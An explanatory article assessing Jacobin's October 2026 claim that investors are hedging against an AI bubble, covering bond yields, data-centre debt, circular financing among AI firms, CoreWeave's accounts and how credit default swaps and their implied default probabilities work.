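# Jacobin's October 2026 report that investors are hedging against an AI bubble

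## What did Jacobin report in October 2026?

On 23 October 2026 the American socialist magazine Jacobin published *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI*, in which Branko Marcetic wrote that major investors were moving their money to protect themselves from the bursting of an AI bubble. Technology companies are spending trillions of dollars on data centres and chips for artificial intelligence, and they are borrowing heavily to do it. Marcetic based his argument on financial newspapers' reports that autumn that investors were buying more and more protection in case the spending fails to pay off. He treated these trades as better evidence of a bubble than any commentator's opinion.

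### Shares, bonds and bubbles

A company that wants to build a data centre can raise money by selling shares in its ownership. Someone who holds 1,000 of a company's 100,000 shares owns 1% of it. The company can also borrow by issuing bonds, which are loans that investors can sell to one another. A ten-year, $1,000 bond with 5% interest pays its buyer $50 a year and returns the $1,000 at the end. If the company misses a payment, it is in default, and its bondholders may recover only part of their money. Shareholders can make a lot of money if the company thrives, but bondholders get at most the promised payments, so they care more about whether the company survives than how fast it grows.

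Fear of default pushes bond prices down. Suppose doubts about the company cut the price of that bond to $800 soon after it comes out. The payments stay the same, so a new buyer who holds the bond to the end earns about 8% a year instead of 5%. That yearly return is the bond's yield, and it rises as the price falls. Traders measure changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a move from 5% to 8% is 300 basis points. Yields also rise when interest rates go up across the economy, so a bond's price can fall for reasons unrelated to the company.

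A bubble is a rise in asset prices well beyond what the assets' future income can justify, followed by a sharp fall. A flat that earns $10,000 a year in rent might sell for $2 million if each buyer expects to resell it for more. Once buyers stop expecting that, the price falls because the rent is too low to justify it.

The most important borrowers in the AI build-out are hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, run very large data centres. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger companies that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. An AI developer that needs 10,000 chips for a year can rent them from a neocloud instead of building its own data centre.

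### The argument

Marcetic starts with complaints that critics had already been making. Most of the leading AI companies lose money. They have raised prices to try to break even, and some business customers have cut back in response. Some of the huge investments that seem to prove demand for AI are circular financing, in which AI companies fund one another and the money returns as purchases. According to Marcetic, people aired these worries in newspapers, blogs and podcasts for a long while, but the markets did not react.

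Jacobin reported that the bonds that finance data centres had dropped sharply in price in recent months, as had the bonds of neoclouds. CoreWeave's bonds had become "distressed", meaning their price was so low that traders saw a serious chance of default. Nearly half of the bonds that some of the biggest technology companies had sold that year for data-centre projects were rated "junk", the label credit-rating agencies give to riskier debt. Trading in credit default swaps on major AI companies had more than quadrupled between July and September. These contracts compensate the buyer if a named borrower defaults.

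Marcetic concludes that investors are "suddenly abandoning" AI debt because they have begun to suspect that the borrowers will not repay it. The evidence supports the milder claim that investors want a higher yield for taking the risk, since every bond sold has a buyer and a lower price raises that buyer's yield. The junk bond figure is weak evidence that investors are leaving, because they bought all of those bonds within the year.

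The figures also describe different companies, and they come from other outlets, including the Financial Times, Bloomberg and Forbes. *Wall Street köper skydd mot AI-krasch*, by the Swedish journalist Johan Colliander (2026), summarised the Financial Times report behind the figure for the surge in swap trading. That figure is based on Morgan Stanley's data for seven companies: Oracle, SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and Nvidia. The seven do not include CoreWeave, a much smaller, heavily indebted neocloud and the only borrower whose bonds Marcetic describes as distressed.

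Marcetic gives several reasons for the change of mood, including that people in finance had started to voice their doubts openly. His main evidence is a paper from the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, which estimates that AI would have to generate $3.5 trillion of revenue from American consumers and businesses by 2032, just under 9% of the country's GDP, to justify the money already going into the build-out. The Wall Street Journal calculated that this would be about as much each year as Americans now spend on food, or seven times what they spend on the internet, phones and other communications.

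Marcetic calls this unprecedented and points to the railway boom, whose capital spending, as a share of GDP, was more than one percentage point lower than that of the AI build-out. Capital spending is what companies put into long-lived assets such as track or data centres, whereas the 9% is what customers would have to pay. The railway comparison therefore shows how much the companies are building, but not whether customers will pay that much.

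Using the Brookings paper here raises a further difficulty. Marcetic presents the trades as evidence independent of punditry. If investors are selling because they have read the same calculations as everyone else, their trades show that people with money at stake found the calculations persuasive, but the trades don't independently test whether the calculations are right.

Marcetic's article makes its strongest claim in the caption under its main photograph. According to the caption, the maths of the AI companies does not add up, and "we know this because" people with money on the line ("investors, bond traders, insurers") are acting like it. The body of the article describes the same people only as "starting to have serious doubts". Its passage on the markets gives examples from bonds and swaps but none of an insurer.

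Other writers drew similar conclusions that week. On 22 October, Grace Blakeley (2026), in *The Big Short, AI edition*, compared the rush for protection to the one before the 2008 financial crisis. Shares had fallen that week in Europe, the United States and Asia. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with large stakes in AI, lost nearly 7% in a day and was worth half as much as in June. Blakeley attributed the falls to oil at $112 a barrel as well as doubts about AI. Higher oil prices raise inflation and, in turn, interest rates, which makes it more expensive to borrow money to build data centres. Some of the fall in AI bonds and shares could therefore have happened without anyone thinking worse of the technology.

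### The magazine and its earlier article

Jacobin's writers approach AI from the socialist left. In August 2026 Nuno Teles, in Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026), argued that bosses will use AI to hold down pay unless workers fight to put it under public control. A month before the article on Wall Street, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Marcetic blamed exaggerated claims about AI for its use in war and health care. The magazine's contributors do not all agree, and in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) Leigh Phillips warned readers on the left against dismissing the technology's dangers as hype. Marcetic's politics are a reason to scrutinize how Marcetic chose and interpreted the article's figures, but a weaker reason to doubt the figures themselves, since reporters at financial newspapers gathered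 most of them.

The magazine had published much the same story in December 2025. Its *Wall Street Is Starting to Short AI* (2025) reported that trading in credit default swaps on American technology giants had risen 90% since early September, in a market that had been "thin to nonexistent" at the start of that year. An anonymous credit executive said investors were shorting companies, mainly Oracle and Meta, to protect themselves. In *Generative AI Bubble Has Begun to Pop*, the blogger Roy Schestowitz (2025) quoted another passage, about critics who accused the chip designer Nvidia of feeding the bubble by investing in its own customers.

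In October 2026 Marcetic wrote that worries about AI's finances had until recently gone "completely unreflected in the markets". That is hard to reconcile with the magazine's own article from ten months earlier, which described investors acting on those worries. Other coverage from that winter supports the earlier account. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Sees AI Bubble Coming* (2025) described investors debating whether to cut their AI holdings before a bubble popped or increase them. Axios' *How to monitor tech debt that could fuel an AI bubble* (2025) reported that yields on the bonds of the biggest technology borrowers had already climbed, and that the price of insuring Oracle's debt for five years had reached its highest level in almost 20 years. By October 2026 the market movements were larger and a major neocloud was in distress, but the signals were similar to those of the previous winter.

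Marcetic also writes that investors had "happily financed" AI debt until a few months before October. By that account, they kept lending well into 2026, long after the magazine had reported that Wall Street was starting to bet on a crash. Both statements can be true, because an investor can lend to a company and also insure the loan.

### Hedging and betting on a fall

A hedge is a position that gains value when something else the investor holds loses value. Suppose a pension fund owns $10 million of Oracle's bonds and pays a yearly premium for a contract that will compensate it if Oracle defaults. If Oracle pays its debts, the fund loses the premiums but collects its interest. The fund hopes for this outcome, just as a homeowner hopes never to claim on fire insurance.

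A hedge fund that owns no Oracle bonds can buy the same contract. The fund then has a short position, which makes money if Oracle's finances get worse and loses the premiums if they don't, without protecting anything the fund owns. A count of contracts traded doesn't distinguish this purchase from one made by an investor who wants Oracle to prosper.

The December 2025 article described credit default swaps as "a form of short" and presented investors who were managing their risk as if they were betting on a crash. A month earlier, Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) had made the distinction, reporting that traders used swaps on Oracle's debt both to hedge and to bet against the AI boom.

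Bloomberg's *Wall Street Races to Cut Its Risk From AI's Borrowing Binge* (2025) described banks that were preparing to lend massive sums to AI companies while looking for ways to shed some of the risk. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that this was the main reason for the swap trading of late 2025. "People haven't become nervous," he said; they were hedging so that they could buy more debt.

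Kedrosky said the market would show real stress instead if the price of default protection rose well above its level at the time, or if the buying shifted from investors covering their own bonds to speculators who owned none. The first change had at least begun by 15 October 2026, when BNN Bloomberg's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026), a Reuters report, put the cost of insuring against defaults by American technology companies at record levels. Kedrosky's reassurance from 2025 therefore does not automatically apply to the market Marcetic was describing.

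Many people doubt the AI boom without betting against it. Steve Eisman, a former hedge fund manager known for his trades during the 2008 crisis, is one of the boom's more prominent critics, yet he appears in The Information's *Why Wall Street’s Big, Bad Bears Aren’t Ready to Bet Against AI Yet*. Bears are investors who expect prices to fall. Holding a short position costs money until prices fall, so someone can think AI companies are overpriced and still not bet against them.

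### Two claims to test

Marcetic's first claim is that large investors are buying protection against a fall in AI. Nine days after the article came out, Hindustan Times' *AI Investors Are Racing to Get Insurance on the Biggest Market Bet in History* (2026) also reported that investors, traders and even technology executives were seeking protection. Prices and trading records can show how much protection they have bought, and to some extent who is buying it.

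Trading records alone can't establish the second claim, that investors' buying reveals a bubble. The claim assumes that the buyers expect a collapse, but the pension fund in the example may not. Suppose the fund thinks there is a 5% chance that Oracle defaults, and expects to lose 60% of its $10 million if that happens. Its average loss is then $300,000, so it can sensibly pay about that much for protection even though it thinks Oracle will very probably repay in full. The claim also assumes that the buyers who do expect a collapse are right, which depends on income the AI companies have yet to earn.

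## Why do investors doubt that AI spending will pay off?

Companies pay for a data centre before it earns anything, so its investors must guess what customers will pay for AI years later. Optimists and pessimists broadly agree on how much companies are spending, but disagree about how much rent the chips will earn and how long the chips will stay useful.

### Spending, cash and debt

In September 2026, Bank of America analysts expected capital spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle to total about $795 billion that year and nearly $1.08 trillion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026). Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend the most in 2026, about $220 billion. Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

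By late October, Bloomberg had also counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by the same five companies. Some of that has nothing to do with AI, and some is rent on leases that run for up to 30 years, so it isn't all due at once. But the commitments limit how quickly the companies could cut back if demand was lower than expected.

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres with money from their other businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, but that has become harder. By October the build-out had pushed free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and capital spending, below zero at Alphabet and Meta. A company with negative free cash flow has to use its savings, borrow or sell shares.

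A company can have negative free cash flow and still report a profit. Suppose a company's operations bring in $60 billion in a year and it pays $100 billion for chips that it expects to use for five years. Its free cash flow is minus $40 billion. But its accounts spread the cost of the chips over the five years, at $20 billion a year, so it reports a profit of $40 billion. If the chips last only three years, the yearly cost is about $33 billion and the actual profit was about $27 billion. Investors who distrust the reported profits of AI companies often doubt that the chips will last as long as the companies assume.

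Companies had raised an estimated $466 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by 20 October, compared with $101 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading*. In January, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, predicted in *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) that AI companies would need so much money that they would have to borrow instead of relying on their own cash. The economists judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but wrote that the boom could last only if AI companies met high expectations for their earnings.

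In October, Eren (2026) found in *Building AI on credit*, also for the BIS, that long-term debt and off-balance-sheet arrangements were paying for a growing share of the build-out. In a typical off-balance-sheet arrangement, a separate company borrows money to build a data centre and rents it to a hyperscaler, so the loan appears in the builder's accounts instead of the hyperscaler's. 张's summary of the BIS's annual report, *国际清算银行：AI泡沫与“循环融资”崩塌，或成全球金融体系最大风险之一*, adds that these long leases have exit clauses. If a hyperscaler leaves a 20-year lease after five years, the builder still owes its lenders and has to find another tenant.

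Some calculations suggest that the hyperscalers themselves will lose money on the build-out. New Left Review's *Awaiting the Crash?*, a fiercely sceptical essay, cites a Financial Times estimate that every large hyperscaler except Amazon will earn a negative return on its investment between 2025 and 2030, even on generous assumptions. Oracle's estimated return is minus 35%. These estimates depend partly on the end date, because a data centre that opens in 2029 will have earned very little by 2030.

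### How a data centre can lose money

In an example with invented numbers, a company borrows $1 billion at 7% interest to buy AI chips and repays the loan in equal annual instalments over five years. Each instalment is $244 million. In the first year, $70 million of that is interest and the rest reduces the loan.

The company rents the chips out for $350 million a year. It spends $70 million a year on electricity, staff and building space, which leaves $280 million. After the loan payment it keeps $36 million a year, or $181 million over the five years, and the chips are then worthless.

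The table shows what happens if one of the assumptions is wrong and the others stay the same.

| What changes | Rent minus running costs, per year | Loan payment, per year | Total after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $280 million | $244 million | $181 million gain |
| The interest rate is 15% instead of 7% | $280 million | $298 million | $92 million loss |
| The chips last four years instead of five | $280 million, then nothing in year five | $244 million | $99 million loss |
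| Rents are 15% lower | $228 million | $244 million | $82 million loss |

The company breaks even at an interest rate of about 12.4%, or if rents are about 10% lower than it planned. It has so little room for error because it borrowed the whole billion. If it had paid half from its own savings, its instalments would be smaller, and a fall in rents would reduce its profit before it made the loan hard to repay.

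If the company is lucky and can still rent out the chips at the same price in a sixth year, it earns another $280 million with no loan left to pay, which is more than it made in the first five years. Much of the argument about AI finances is therefore about whether customers will still rent old chips. Nvidia regularly releases faster ones, and a customer who can rent a new chip may not want one from five years ago.

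The evidence from 2026 favours the optimists on this point. Fortune (2026) reported that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts in August that rental prices for Nvidia's newest chips were setting records and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier. Intrator has an interest in saying so, but CoreWeave would struggle to charge more for old chips if customers were abandoning them. It is less clear whether those prices will last through the build-out. Old chips are valuable while new ones are scarce, and the hyperscalers plan to spend over $1 trillion in 2027, much of it on increasing the supply of new chips.

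### Oil and interest rates

Factors outside the AI industry also push up the cost of borrowing. Expensive oil raises the price of building materials, and it adds to inflation, which pushes up interest rates. When rates rise, investors can earn more from US government bonds (Treasuries), which they regard as very safe, so they demand even higher returns to lend to riskier borrowers.

Ten-year Treasuries yielded 5.02% on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). A company paying two percentage points more than the government for a ten-year loan would therefore pay about 7%, the rate in the example. At the time, traders saw a roughly 95% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise its rate by a quarter of a percentage point the following week.

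New Left Review argues that one interest-rate rise too many could push investments in AI into loss and make speculators pull out. The example suggests that a single rise would have very little effect. If the rate were 7.25% instead of 7%, the yearly instalment would go up by less than $2 million, and the company would still make a profit. The rate would have to rise by more than five percentage points to eliminate that profit. Higher rates also don't change the payments on existing fixed-rate loans, so they mostly affect future data centres.

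Some AI companies have faced an increase of that size, but general interest rates can't explain it. The yield on a five-year CoreWeave bond rose from 10% in July to 15% in October, according to an Economist article quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). Treasury yields would have had to be close to zero in July to account for a five-point rise. Most of the increase must be the extra return investors wanted for the risk of lending to CoreWeave in particular. This supports Marcetic's reading of CoreWeave's bonds, but it is weak evidence about bonds from Alphabet or Microsoft.

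Pressure from oil prices had also eased by December. Brent crude, an international benchmark, closed at $91.63 a barrel on the 4th, well below the $112 that Blakeley gave for October. Traders still expected two more interest rate rises in 2027, down from three before weak American jobs figures came out that day.

### Circular financing

Investors usually look at sales to judge whether customers will pay for AI, but circular financing makes sales harder to interpret. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which uses the money to buy $10 billion of the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of extra revenue and the developer reports a successful fundraising round, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. In effect, the chipmaker has swapped chips for shares, and the value of those shares depends on whether the developer eventually finds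 paying customers.

An early example was the $20 billion that Elon Musk's company xAI raised in 2025. Semafor's *Circular investment deals by major AI companies spark ‘bubble’ fears* (2025) reported that part of it came from Nvidia, and that people expected xAI to spend it on Nvidia's chips.

Newer deals involve more companies. Lee (2026), in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*, a Korean essay on these arrangements, follows the money through one of them:

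1. SoftBank sold bonds to investors in September 2026.
2. On 1 October it used the proceeds to send OpenAI the last $10 billion of an investment.
3. OpenAI spends that money on data-centre rent and on chips.
4. The rent goes to an energy company in SoftBank's own group, and the chip money goes to Nvidia.
5. Nvidia owns shares in OpenAI and has guaranteed the rent.

The bond investors in the first step put in money from outside the circle. SoftBank's ability to repay them depends partly on the value of its stake in OpenAI.

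Nvidia agreed in August to guarantee up to $105 billion of what an OpenAI subsidiary owes for the land, power and buildings of a data centre in Ohio, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing, which Lee cites. Nvidia is the site's only chip supplier. The guarantee costs Nvidia nothing at first and helps it sell more chips, because lenders will finance a customer they would otherwise refuse. But if OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia has to pay instead, most likely at a time when demand for AI is weak and Nvidia's own sales are falling.

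Broadcom, which also designs AI chips, has done something similar for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to New Left Review, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone proposed a separate company that would raise about $35 billion, nearly all of it debt, to buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom guarantees the safest $30 billion of the debt, so investors who hold that part are relying on Broadcom for repayment. Investors who hold the remaining $4 billion of debt have no such guarantee and would be the first to lose money after the shareholders.

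*Circular relationships among AI firms* (BIS Bulletin 137, 1 October 2026) is the BIS's first attempt to count these arrangements. According to Lee's summary, the bulletin covers 1,246 AI companies and 972 investments. Between 2021 and 2025, 55.2% of the investment in AI companies came from other AI companies. That figure alone doesn't show circular financing, since one AI company can invest in another without selling it anything.

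The bulletin also looked for circular investments, in which the investor and the company it invested in were supplier and customer. These made up 16.1% of the investments between AI companies but 46.4% of the money, so they were on average more than four times as large as the others. Since 55.2% of the money that went into AI companies came from other AI companies, about 26% of the total came from their own suppliers or customers.

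A quarter is a large share, but most of the investment is still outside such circles. The bulletin's figures also cover investments in companies, not what hyperscalers spend on their own data centres. But the figures stop at the end of 2025, and Lee calculates that Nvidia's stakes in other companies grew from $35.1 billion in late January 2026 to $93.9 billion in late July. Some of that increase may come from rising share prices instead of new purchases.

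Selling to customers on credit is normal in many industries. Car makers lend people the money to buy their cars, which works well as long as the buyers have jobs. The BIS is more worried about the lack of transparency. Its annual report in June said that companies often disclose the terms of circular deals poorly and that borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once, according to Quartz (2026). Two lenders could each believe that they can seize the same $1 billion of chips if a borrower defaults, and neither could discover the conflict from the published accounts.

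### CoreWeave

CoreWeave's accounts show the worked example on a larger scale. The company rents out Nvidia's chips and measures its size in electrical power. By the end of September it was running more than 1.7 gigawatts of capacity, double the figure at the start of the year, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts in total.

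CoreWeave's revenue from July to September was $3.66 billion, up 168% in a year. Its operating income, which is what remained after running costs and wear on its chips, was $207 million, but its interest expense was $846 million. It lost $709 million in the quarter and had debts of about $46.9 billion at the end of it, as Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*.

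CoreWeave's operating income was about 24 cents for every dollar of interest. This makes the company look closer to default than it is, because operating income includes a charge for wear on the chips that doesn't use any cash that quarter. But CoreWeave will need to replace the chips one day, and by then it must also have repaid the loans it used to buy them.

CoreWeave's interest bill is a little over 7% of its debt per year. Investors in its unsecured bonds were asking for about twice that, and some of the yields passed 16% (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*), so much of the debt must date from before the autumn or be secured in some way. If CoreWeave had to replace all its borrowing at 15%, it would pay about $1.8 billion in interest each quarter, almost half of its current revenue. It doesn't have to do this soon, because its loans come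 due over several years. But the calculation explains why its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts that the company didn't intend to issue more unsecured debt at those yields through 2027.

Unsecured lenders have a general claim on CoreWeave but no right to particular chips or contracts. The company is planning a different sort of loan that would give lenders a claim on payments from specific customers. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, Dina reports. Lenders seem to trust those customers far more than they trust CoreWeave. The data centre in the example makes money at around 7% but not at 15%, so CoreWeave's future depends heavily on how much it can borrow this way. The plan helps holders of its unsecured bonds by keeping the company going, but it also promises other lenders the payments from some of its best contracts.

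CoreWeave expects capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 and should add about one gigawatt that year. At that price, the remaining capacity in its contracts would cost roughly another $100 billion, though costs may change and landlords may pay for some of the buildings. According to Wheatley, CoreWeave told analysts that most of the money for 2027 would come from customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia. It expected about $9 billion from customers within three months. This funding reduces its need for lenders but makes it more dependent on the companies it already does business with.

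CoreWeave's supporters point to its backlog, the amount customers have contracted to pay it in future. The backlog rose from $104 billion in June to $132.5 billion in September, almost three times the company's debt. But CoreWeave must spend a good part of that money on electricity, chips and interest, and it receives the money only if it delivers the computing capacity on time and its customers, including OpenAI, can pay.

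### The case for the spending

Sales of AI chips have so far beaten most fears about them. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter it announced in November 2026, double the figure of a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. At that rate it would take Nvidia about five months to earn the full $105 billion that it has guaranteed for the Ohio data centre. (Xinhua relayed a report on 4 December that Nvidia was expected to miss the deadline for filing its full quarterly accounts.)

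Nvidia's sales show that its customers believe in AI enough to spend enormous sums on it, but they are weaker evidence that the spending will pay off. If Meta buys $10 billion of chips, Nvidia's revenue and Meta's capital spending both rise by $10 billion before anyone has used the chips. Reuters noted that heavy spending had lifted corporate profits in general over the past few years. Those profits call for the same caution, because they would shrink if the spending stopped.

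The hyperscalers can also survive mistakes that would ruin a neocloud. If one of Alphabet's data centres stood empty, the company could still repay its lenders from Google's advertising revenue. Shareholders would have reason to complain about the waste, but bondholders would probably get their interest on time. An investor can therefore reasonably believe that hyperscalers are overspending on AI and still be happy to lend to most of them. Lending to Oracle is harder to justify because, according to New Left Review, its debt is five times its shareholders' equity.

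The strongest evidence for the spending is demand from people who pay to use AI. Chip rents have reached record highs, and some companies have used much more AI than they planned. Uber spent its annual AI budget in a single quarter, according to New Left Review, which presents this as a warning because Uber and others then became more careful. But when customers use several times as much as they expected, the seller has a problem with pricing more than with demand. It is still unclear how much customers will use once their finance departments are monitoring the cost.

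OpenAI's revenue, the best-known measure of that demand, has recently stopped growing. The company ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue (the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year), according to media reports cited by Xinhua. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal fourth-quarter target, which must have been about $62 billion. Customers had shown little enthusiasm for its newest model, GPT-6.2.

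New Left Review puts OpenAI's commitments to Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave and other suppliers at $852 billion by the end of 2030. Spread evenly over five years, that would be about $170 billion a year, more than three times OpenAI's current annual revenue of $50 billion. Anthropic has made similar commitments worth $330 billion by 2029. Some of these commitments are binding contracts and others are little more than statements of intent, and outsiders can't tell how much belongs in each group.

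OpenAI can pay for a while with investors' money, having raised $122 billion in its latest round. Two months without growth is also a short time, and a popular new model could restart growth. But suppliers have borrowed money expecting OpenAI to grow very quickly. If it grows slowly, it could remain one of the most successful software companies in history and still be unable to pay for all the data centres that others are building for it.

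## How does insurance against an AI company's default work?

Investors who have lent money to OpenAI's suppliers can pay someone else to take on the risk of default by buying a credit default swap (CDS), which works much like insurance on a loan.

### The contract

A swap has a buyer and a seller, and it names a borrower, such as Oracle, that takes no part in the deal. The buyer and seller agree on how much to insure and for how long. Five-year contracts are the easiest to trade, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *CDS Indices Primer* (2025). The buyer pays a premium every three months. If Oracle defaults before the contract ends, the premiums stop and the seller makes up the loss on the insured amount of Oracle's debt.

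Traders quote the price as a spread, which is the yearly cost of cover in basis points of the amount insured. Oracle's five-year spread stood at 288 basis points, or 2.88%, on 15 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026). At that price, insuring $10 million of bonds costs $288,000 a year.

Investors usually buy this insurance from a dealer at a bank. The dealer may not want to keep the risk, so it looks for someone to sell it the same protection. A hedge fund or an insurance company might agree because it wants the income. Much like an owner of Oracle's bonds, the fund or insurer then receives regular payments as long as Oracle doesn't default and takes a large loss if it does.

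### What counts as a default

For an American company, the two events that normally trigger the contract are bankruptcy and a failure to pay. The threshold for a failure to pay is low, according to Carruzzo and King's *Credit Derivatives*, a guide for lawyers. Missing $1 million is enough once any grace period has run out. CoreWeave's interest bill is $846 million a quarter, so almost any missed payment on its bonds would qualify.

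Some investors used to exploit the low threshold by getting a company to miss a payment on purpose. Since January 2020, most contracts have paid out on a missed payment only if it results from or causes a decline in the company's finances.

The contract covers bonds and loans but not rent. Suppose Meta used an exit clause to leave a data centre, and the separate company that built it could no longer repay its lenders. A swap on Meta would pay those lenders nothing as long as Meta kept paying its own debt. The lenders could still buy the swap as a rough hedge, since bad news about data centres would probably raise its value.

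Contracts on American companies also tend to exclude restructuring, in which a borrower changes the terms of its debt. Most large companies restructure through the bankruptcy courts, and a bankruptcy filing would trigger the swap anyway. But if CoreWeave persuaded its bondholders out of court to wait two more years for their money, buyers of protection could receive no payout.

A committee of ten dealers and five investment firms uses public information to decide whether a default has happened. If fewer than 80% of the members agree, the question goes to outside reviewers, under rules that Markit's *The CDS Big Bang* (2009) describes. The dealers are the ones that trade the most swaps. They know the contracts very well, but they may also gain or lose money from the decision.

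### The payout

The payout depends on what the borrower's debt is worth after the default. If the bonds trade at 30 cents on the dollar, the recovery rate is 30% and the loss is 70%, so the seller owes $7 million on $10 million of cover.

Before 2005, buyers usually had to hand over the defaulted bonds in exchange for their full face value. This worked badly when investors had bought more protection than there were bonds, because they all needed bonds at the same time and drove up the price. Dealers now hold an auction that sets one price for everybody. With invented numbers, it works like this:

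1. Dealers state the prices at which they would buy and sell the defaulted bonds. The average gives a starting price of 32 cents.
2. Investors who hold swaps can ask to buy or sell actual bonds. The requests to sell exceed the requests to buy by $200 million.
3. Over the next two or three hours, bidders offer to buy the extra $200 million. The organisers accept the highest bids first and work downwards until they have found buyers for all of it.
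4. The lowest bid they had to accept was 30 cents, and this becomes the final price for every swap on that borrower.

An investor who owned $10 million of the bonds now has $7 million from the swap and bonds worth $3 million, so the default has cost only the premiums. A hedge fund that owned no bonds gets the same $7 million, and most of it is profit. Both depend on the seller being able to pay.

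### Making money without a default

None of the companies whose spreads jumped in October had defaulted or signalled that they might, as BNN Bloomberg noted at the time. Swaps on their debt still became more valuable because new buyers were willing to pay more for the same cover.

In an example from S&P Dow Jones Indices, an investor buys protection at 141 basis points and the price then rises to 400. On $10 million of debt, the investor pays $141,000 a year for protection that would cost a new buyer $400,000. The investor can sell the same protection at the new price and keep the difference of $259,000 a year. If the borrower defaults, the investor collects on one contract and pays out on the other.

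A default would also end the income of $259,000 a year, so the investor may prefer to close the contract for a single payment. With nearly five years left, that payment would be about $1 million, which is less than five times $259,000 because the income might have stopped early and money received later is worth less than money today.

Swaps can therefore appeal to people who think a default is very unlikely. If someone buys $10 million of protection on Meta at 108 basis points and the spread soon rises to 150, they make about $180,000, even if Meta never misses a payment.

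The buyer loses money in the same way when fears of default fade. In the primer's example, an investor buys $10 million of protection on an index of 100 riskier North American companies in November 2020 and closes the position three months later. The spread has narrowed by only half a percentage point, from 333 to 283 basis points, but the investor has lost about $323,000, including premiums.

### The upfront payment

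The buyer pays in two parts. Since 2009, contracts on North American companies have carried a yearly premium of either 1% or 5% of the amount insured, regardless of the market spread. A single payment at the start makes up the difference. Because the premiums are uniform, traders can easily cancel one contract against another. Under the old system, an investor who bought at 141 basis points and sold at 400 was left with two contracts whose payments didn't match.

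In October, Hedgeweek reported a spread of about 1,090 basis points, or 10.9%, for CoreWeave. To insure $10 million, a buyer had to pay $1.82 million upfront and then $125,000 a quarter. The quarterly payments add up to $500,000 a year, which is the 5% premium. At that spread, the cover should cost $1.09 million a year, $590,000 more than the premium.

The upfront payment is roughly that yearly shortfall multiplied by the number of years the seller can expect to collect premiums. Dividing $1.82 million by $590,000 gives about 3.1 years. The contract lasts five years, but the premiums stop if CoreWeave defaults. At the level of risk implied by the spread, the seller would collect them for about 3.3 years on average. Later payments are also worth less in today's money, which lowers the figure to about three.

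The standard contract requires the buyer to pay something upfront whenever the spread is higher than the fixed premium. If the spread is lower, the seller pays the buyer instead. 财联社's *市场真慌了？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the rush for protection, attributes the upfront payment to extremely strong demand. Demand may well have raised the price, but the contract requires the payment whatever the reason for the higher spread.

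This cover is expensive. If CoreWeave does not default within five years, the buyer will have paid $4.32 million to insure $10 million of debt. If CoreWeave defaults after two years and bondholders recover 40%, the buyer will have paid $2.82 million and will receive $6 million.

### From a price to a probability

News reports often turn a spread into a chance of default. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of defaulting within a year, and its bondholders would then recover 40 cents on the dollar. A default would cost them 60 cents, so the average loss is 6 cents per dollar. The seller of protection needs a spread of about 600 basis points to break even. Analysts do the same calculation backwards:

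**yearly default intensity = spread ÷ (1 − recovery rate)**

The default intensity is the yearly rate at which a company that has not already defaulted would do so. *CDS spreads and hazard rates*, a tutorial on the method, approximates it as the CDS spread divided by one minus the recovery rate. For CoreWeave, a spread of 10.9% and a recovery rate of 40% give 0.109 ÷ 0.6 = 0.182, or about 18% a year.

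Multiplying 18% by five would give a chance of about 91% over five years. That is too high, because CoreWeave can't default in its fourth year if it already did so in its second. The formula for a period of *T* years allows for this:

**chance of default within *T* years = 1 − e^(−intensity × *T*)**

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. For CoreWeave over five years, the formula gives 1 − e^(−0.182 × 5), or about 60%. The Economist article quoted by Econbrowser gave a figure slightly above 60%. The table shows how the risk increases over time.

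| Year | Chance that CoreWeave defaults during the year | Chance that it has survived to the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| 4 | 9.6% | 48.4% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 40.3% |

The formula assumes that CoreWeave, if it survives, is as likely to default in the fifth year as in the first. The chance in the middle column falls each year only because CoreWeave may already have defaulted.

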